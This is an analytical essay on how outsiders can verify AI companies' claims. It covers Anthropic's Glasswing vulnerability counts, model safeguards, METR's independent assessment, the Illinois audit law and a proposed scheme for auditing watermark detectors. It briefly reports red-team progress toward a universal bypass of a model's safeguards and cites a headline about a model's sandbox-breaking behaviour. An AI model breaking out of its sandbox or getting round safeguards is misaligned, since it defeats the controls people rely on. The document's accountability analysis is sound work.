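Anthropic also publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved some of the first figures.

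| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. This partly answers Schneier and Lie, who complained in April that Anthropic showed "a highlight reel" without saying how often Mythos raised false alarms. But Anthropic chose the firms and gave priority to flaws that looked serious, so the rate for the other 31,590 could be quite different. Anthropic also counts a flaw as confirmed if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the affected code is hard to reach.

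The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been harder to convince. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Mythos's first five findings there were one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. By early November, curl's maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from this service, rejecting 19 and confirming six (24%) as minor. One project can't represent all 680 that have received reports, but the contrast with 94% shows how much the figure depends on who does the checking and what counts as a flaw.

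Maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws and has been one of the project's harshest critics. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings and compares them with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the project look like a near-total failure. But Anthropic had not yet reported 32,879 of those to anyone who could fix them. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's total, or 4% by VulnCheck's count. Anthropic still needs to explain why its total is so much higher than the number of fixes in its list, especially as Garrity had pointed out a similar gap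 in September.

A low patch rate weakens Glasswing as a defence, but it doesn't refute the warning, because attackers can exploit real flaws that nobody has fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This may mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. Comparing them with equally serious flaws that people found without AI would be more informative.

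The results from partners' private software are almost impossible to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That count relies on a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but partners with little to report may have been less likely to reply, so multiplying the survey results could exaggerate the total. Schneier had already objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

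### From fifty organisations to the public

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

Anthropic said its new safeguards were now good enough. They use separate AI systems called classifiers, which detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way round the safeguards and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

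Both of Anthropic's statements may have been true when it made them, since it had been working on the safeguards for months. But the company hadn't said in its April announcement what test result would justify a release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and tested the safeguards at different levels on 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5:

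| User | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No special access | 50 |
| Approved for defensive work | 46 |
| Approved to carry out test attacks | 0 |

At the last of these levels, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. The main protection against misuse at that level is therefore Anthropic's vetting of its customers, which this test doesn't measure.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That is possible if the old safeguards mostly blocked harmless requests. To check the claim, outsiders would need the safeguards' error rates on both dangerous and harmless requests.

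### Tests for a danger warning

A company that finds a serious flaw can't publish the details until there is a fix, but it can later prove that it already had them. In April Anthropic began publishing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its unpublished findings. If a report it releases later matches its hash, Anthropic must have written the report by the time it published the hash. By 2 November its public list had 7,349 entries.

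A hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious, or that an AI model found it without help. A company could also publish thousands of hashes and reveal only the successes. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries on its list, and VulnCheck counted 419 of them. But the list's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Outsiders who want proof of the date can save their own copies of the list.

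Confirmation from affected third parties is more convincing when the vendor doesn't choose them. An outside researcher could draw 200 entries at random from Anthropic's list and, with the company's help, ask the maintainers whether each flaw was real, new and serious. If they all answered, the results would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Some maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, so a second expert should check a few of the answers.

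Governments can repeat the dangerous experiments that a company can't publish. The British test was useful because the institute ran other companies' models on the same tasks and reported where Mythos failed. The institute plans to add simulated networks with active defenders, which would test whether the warning holds for defended networks, a question its first evaluation did not settle.

A warning should also include predictions with dates. Anthropic promised in April to report on Glasswing within 90 days, and did so in 45. But its forecast that similar abilities would spread before long had no deadline, so it could hardly be proved wrong. The company could have predicted, for instance, that by 7 October 2026 a model anyone can download would finish The Last Ones in at least three of ten attempts. Precautions wouldn't spoil this prediction the way they did with Michelangelo, because The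 Last Ones is a simulated network that stays the same even when people repair real ones.

Testing a prediction about actual harm requires a comparison group. If more organisations want protection than a vendor can supply, the vendor could choose among them by lottery and later compare break-ins at the organisations it chose with break-ins at those still waiting. Serious break-ins are uncommon, so the groups would have to be large.

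A vendor that attaches probabilities to its predictions can build up a track record. One common measure, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A company that gives a disaster a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. A lower average is better, so a company that keeps predicting disasters with great confidence pays heavily for being wrong.

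Buyers often have to act before any of this evidence arrives. A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the precaution would then prevent and *C* is its cost. A hospital that gives Anthropic's warning only a 5% chance of being right should spend $10,000 to avoid a $1 million loss, but not $100,000. In response to Mythos, the AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, which also protect against ordinary hackers. A hospital can justify those even if it doubts the warning, and ask for stronger evidence before it buys an expensive new defence from the company that issued it.

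## Comparing the bodies that could verify AI claims

A hospital that wants stronger evidence needs it from someone other than the vendor. Several kinds of organisation already check what AI companies say. They differ in who appoints them, who pays them, what they can see, whether they can publish without the vendor's consent, and what happens after a failed check.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tested Mythos. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Governments appoint and fund both, so neither needs AI companies' money. But both need the companies' help to see anything that isn't public, and they have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

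CAISI can test a model without anyone's consent if the model is publicly downloadable. In September 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But governments have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so its criticism of a foreign competitor warrants a second opinion.

Neither institute can fine a company or stop a release. The British institute made progress towards a universal method of bypassing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Both concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so testing a watermark would be new work for them, though they have the statistical skills to do it.

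### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Donations fund its work. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. The British institute is one of its donors, so the two bodies' opinions are not entirely independent.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study is a good test of how independent an evaluator can be when the company decides what the evaluator sees, though the work did not concern watermarks.

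Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

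Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, and METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or nearly tripled. METR's greater confidence in "about twice" depends partly on evidence that readers can't see.

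Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and an analysis of what might slow the research down. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

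Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a competitor would want to know which methods had worked. It's also hard to say which results the company would have preferred to hide, because a finding that AI is accelerating its research, for example, may alarm regulators but please investors.

METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. An earlier METR study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, included a similar statement and reported hardly any important redactions. Such statements let readers tell a well-documented report from one they have to take largely on trust.

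Anthropic also withdrew a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed this and also reported that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

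### How METR criticised the company's own report

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR had read. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

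METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

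METR (2026) had made an earlier criticism in May, when it judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey.

Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

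METR's published criticism counts against the fear that friendship would keep it quiet. The objection about access has more support. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it could not insist on the computing check or make Anthropic correct the August report.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems similar to what its own employees have. This access should help METR notice problems, but it won't help readers much if the evidence stays inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

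A watermark audit could avoid most of this trouble because a detector's error rates would not help a competitor build a better language model. A contract for testing a detector could therefore let the vendor redact only its keys and any unfixed weakness that would help a forger.

### Private auditors

Commercial auditors could work on a larger scale than METR. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop this kind of auditing. AVERI is a think tank, as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*, so it designs rules for auditors and leaves the audits to others.

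*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by AVERI with co-authors from dozens of organisations, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general.

The levels would be useful for watermarks because they indicate how far to trust an audit. An auditor who spent a week with a detector set up by the vendor could not honestly claim the fourth level. A buyer could ask for a specific level in the contract, as some buyers ask for a Type II report on data security.

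AVERI also has conflicts of interest to manage. Its donors include a company that works on AI insurance and could gain business if audits became common. The Decoder reports that AVERI has also accepted money from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. METR does not accept donations from AI company employees.

Anthropic already uses a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names all three, says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses, and a harsh report could make those services harder to sell.

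### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, applies its strictest rules to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, 2026). From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one.

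The auditor examines whether the company has obeyed the law and assesses its internal controls. The main safeguards are:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety.
- The company must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with parts blacked out.
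- The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

The rules would bar an auditor from owning shares in its client or earning a bonus for passing it. But the company would still choose and pay the auditor, who would therefore have a reason to please it to win next year's contract. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, even though it limited how long an auditor could keep a client.

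The public may also learn little. Under the Illinois law, the audited company publishes the summary, whereas METR could at least write its own conclusions. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the company must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

Another difficulty is that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accountants have but AI auditors have barely begun to write. The first AI auditors will therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves, and clients will choose which auditor to hire.

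New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 don't require audits. Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they use outside evaluators, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* distinguishes from a duty to use them. A company could comply by describing very limited use of outside evaluators.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
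|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2028 | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous channel | No | Yes |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The three laws don't normally cover claims about watermarks or detectors. They address catastrophic risk, which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. A detector error that leads to students being wrongly accused of cheating falls far short of that. Companies such as Pangram and Workado also don't train models large enough for the laws to apply. An audit could cover a watermark if a large developer's safety framework relied on it to prevent a catastrophe, but the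 developer could avoid this by leaving the watermark out of the framework.

The laws apply much more directly to the other kind of joint supplier, the firm that sells both hacking ability and a defence against it, because large-scale cyberattacks are one of the dangers they cover. An Illinois auditor could therefore ask whether the safeguards on a model like Mythos work as the developer promises in its framework, but not whether the defensive service is worth its price.

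### Industry bodies

The C2PA coalition maintains the format for provenance metadata, and companies that use the format run the coalition. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all on its steering committee, and members' fees pay for its work. It runs a programme to check that products follow its specification, and a product that doesn't can lose the certificates it needs to sign files. METR and the government institutes have no real penalty to impose.

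But the programme checks whether a product handles signatures properly. It doesn't measure how often metadata survives on social media, and a picture with a valid signature can still be misleading. In September 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture from another camera as authentic. Once the problem was public, Nikon quickly suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but that response depended on a customer discovering the problem.

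The task forces of companies that signed the EU's code of practice are even less independent of the vendors, so they would be a poor choice to run a test or decide who has passed.

### Testing without permission

Journalists and academics have supplied much of the best evidence about detectors. Nobody appoints them, their funding comes from publishers or research grants, and they can publish whatever they find. But they have only the access an ordinary customer has, and the company can sometimes revoke it.

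In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that X blamed for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but a small organisation may not be able to pay for eight months of litigation. An AI company's terms of service may similarly forbid automated queries or attempts to get round a safeguard, and a realistic test of a watermark needs both.

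In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on privacy and on reporting flaws, or close their accounts for the same work. Because a company might call any unwelcome test bad faith, the proposal would let independent reviewers decide who qualifies or hear appeals from people whose accounts it has closed.

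A voluntary promise not to punish critics is weak protection, because the companies most likely to punish them are the least likely to make it. A law would be stronger, but in October 2024 American officials declined to exempt AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. They reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from the platforms' control of accounts and terms of service, which copyright law doesn't govern.

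Safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers access to a detector that a firm keeps private. A researcher could test the public checker for Google's images without fear of a ban, but would still have to ask Anthropic for access to its text detector. For watermarks, the rule would need to require anyone who finds an easy way to forge a mark to tell the vendor and wait, perhaps 90 days, before publishing the method, though they could publish the error rates immediately.

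### The answers side by side

The last row covers the national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, since they have powers that the others lack.

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it can see | Can it publish without consent? | What follows a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and CAISI | Government | Taxpayers | Public models, and others if the company agrees | Yes for public models; otherwise it depends on the agreement | Bad publicity |
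| METR | The company invites it | Donors | What the company agrees to show | Its conclusions, but not confidential evidence | Bad publicity |
| Auditor under Illinois law | The audited company | The audited company | Everything reasonably necessary | No provision for it; the company publishes a summary | Possible action by the state |
| C2PA | Member companies | Member companies | What applicants submit | It depends on the members | Loss of certificates |
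| Code of practice task forces | Signatories, with the European Commission | Signatories and the Commission | What members share | It depends on the members | No set penalty |
| Journalists and researchers | Nobody | Publishers and grants | What a customer sees | Yes, with some legal risk | Bad publicity |
| EU national authorities | Member states | Taxpayers | Documents, systems and premises | Yes, apart from trade secrets | Correction or a fine |

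The bodies that are freest to publish their findings tend to have the least access. The Illinois auditors will have access to almost everything, but no right of their own to publish. The EU authorities compare best overall, though they have no official benchmark and few specialists. Nemecek and colleagues found no body that could audit text watermarks or accredit someone else to do it.

### A structure for watermark claims

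The missing body could be fairly small if the EU authorities used outside laboratories for the testing and kept the enforcement for themselves. It might work like this:

1. A national accreditation body approves a pool of perhaps eight laboratories. Each must show that it can measure error rates correctly on texts whose origin the accreditor knows, and must sell no advice to the vendors it tests.
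2. As in the Gujarat experiment, the authority assigns each vendor a laboratory at random, a second laboratory repeats one test in five, and a common fund pays for the work at a fixed price. A yearly levy on vendors fills the fund.
3. The laboratory buys the vendor's output through ordinary accounts and keeps its samples secret until the test is over.
4. It publishes the true-positive and false-positive rates for each language, length and kind of editing, and the vendor can't stop publication.
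5. Anyone who suffers from a flag can ask a laboratory in the pool to review it. The vendor pays for the review if the flag was wrong.

If a detector made more errors than its vendor had published, the vendor would have 90 days to fix it or withdraw the claim. After that, the authority could fine the vendor. Companies would still choose their own watermarks.

A laboratory's review could not prove that a student wrote an essay. But the laboratory could query the detector to find out whether the score was only just above the threshold, whether the passage was too short, or whether the student had used the AI system only for permitted proofreading. The school would then have to decide the case on other evidence.

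### What it would cost

Suppose 100 vendors take part, roughly the number that have signed the providers' section of the EU code. A text test could use 400 marked texts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, enough to measure the true-positive rate in each language to within five percentage points. The laboratory would check all 9,600 texts in three forms (untouched, lightly edited and paraphrased), for a total of 28,800 checks.

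The laboratory would also run the detector on 3,000 human-written texts in each language, 72,000 in all. If the detector flagged about 1% of the texts in each language, the laboratory could estimate the false-positive rate for that language to within 0.4 percentage points. If the detector flagged none of the 72,000, the overall false-positive rate would probably be below one in 24,000.

Nearly all the expense is staff, because the machine time is cheap. If each marked text has 400 tokens, the laboratory needs 3.84 million tokens, which would cost $480 even at Anthropic's price of $125 per million for Mythos Preview.

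METR's study of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. A watermark test asks narrower questions, so three months of one person's time seems a reasonable guess. With 220 working days in a year, the total comes to:

| Task | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Full yearly tests | 100 vendors, three months each | 25 |
| Repeats by a second laboratory | One test in five | 5 |
| Short tests after new models come out | Two per vendor, 11 days each | 10 |
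| Inspections of text watermark keys | 50 vendors, 22 days each | 5 |
| Disputed flags | 2,200 cases, one day each | 10 |
| Total | | 55 |

AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI has a target of $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person-year with overheads. At that rate, 55 person-years would cost roughly $25.5 million. Adding $10,000 per vendor for accounts, computing and human-written texts brings the total to about $26.5 million a year.

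The figure for disputes is the least certain. It assumes that people check 100 million human-written texts a year with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and that 22% of the 10,000 writers wrongly flagged ask for a review. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be 220,000 disputes and 1,000 person-years of work, more than any pool of laboratories could handle. Making vendors pay for each overturned flag would give them a strong reason to set a high threshold, and anyone could see from the published true-positive rates if the threshold was so high that the detector was useless.

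### Objections

A shortage of experts is more likely to affect the key inspections than the watermark tests. The plan needs about twice as many people as METR's technical staff, which numbers fewer than 30. But testing a watermark takes much less specialised knowledge than judging whether an AI system might escape human control. Three academics ran the SynthID-Text experiment with free software and two models that anyone can download. The plan would need statisticians, programmers and people who between them can read 24 languages, as well as security specialists for the five person-years of key inspections.

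**Auditors could leak the keys.** Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key it used to run public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR limits its most confidential information to the researchers who need it and uses codenames, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

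The best protection is to give the laboratories no secrets, since they can measure error rates through the detector without holding a key. The inspectors could work at the vendor's office, on the vendor's machines, and take away only their notes. Auditors already examine how companies manage secret keys in other security-sensitive fields.

**The levy should depend on revenue.** An equal share of $26.5 million would be $265,000, which would ruin some start-ups. If the ten largest vendors paid $2 million each and the 60 smallest paid $2,000 each, the remaining 30 would owe about $213,000 each. Two million dollars is about 0.0005% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. Large vendors might complain that they were subsidising competitors, but their detectors affect far more people. A small firm that used another company's watermark unchanged might need only the short test.

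**Standards would be set too early.** In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A formal audit could therefore make a guess look official.

The objection is weaker for watermarks, because people have long known how to count misses and false alarms. It is harder to settle which edits to test against, since new rewriting tools keep appearing. A committee in which buyers and independent researchers hold most of the votes could revise the set of edits each year. It could publish results on new kinds of edits for a year before they counted toward compliance. The rules should fix how vendors report their error rates but let them change the watermark.

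**The vendors would capture the auditors.** Random assignment removes auditors' fear of losing a client, but not the influence of friendships or the prospect of a better-paid job at a vendor. The offer to a member of METR's team shows how small this field is. Requiring auditors to wait a year before joining a company they have tested would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

Repeat tests provide a more direct check. If one laboratory's results were regularly more favourable to vendors than the second laboratory's, the authority could remove the first laboratory from the pool. Repeat tests would miss a bias that all eight laboratories shared, for instance if they all accepted the vendors' idea of what counts as light editing. Journalists and academics would therefore still need to be free to run their own tests and publish results that disagreed with the official ones.
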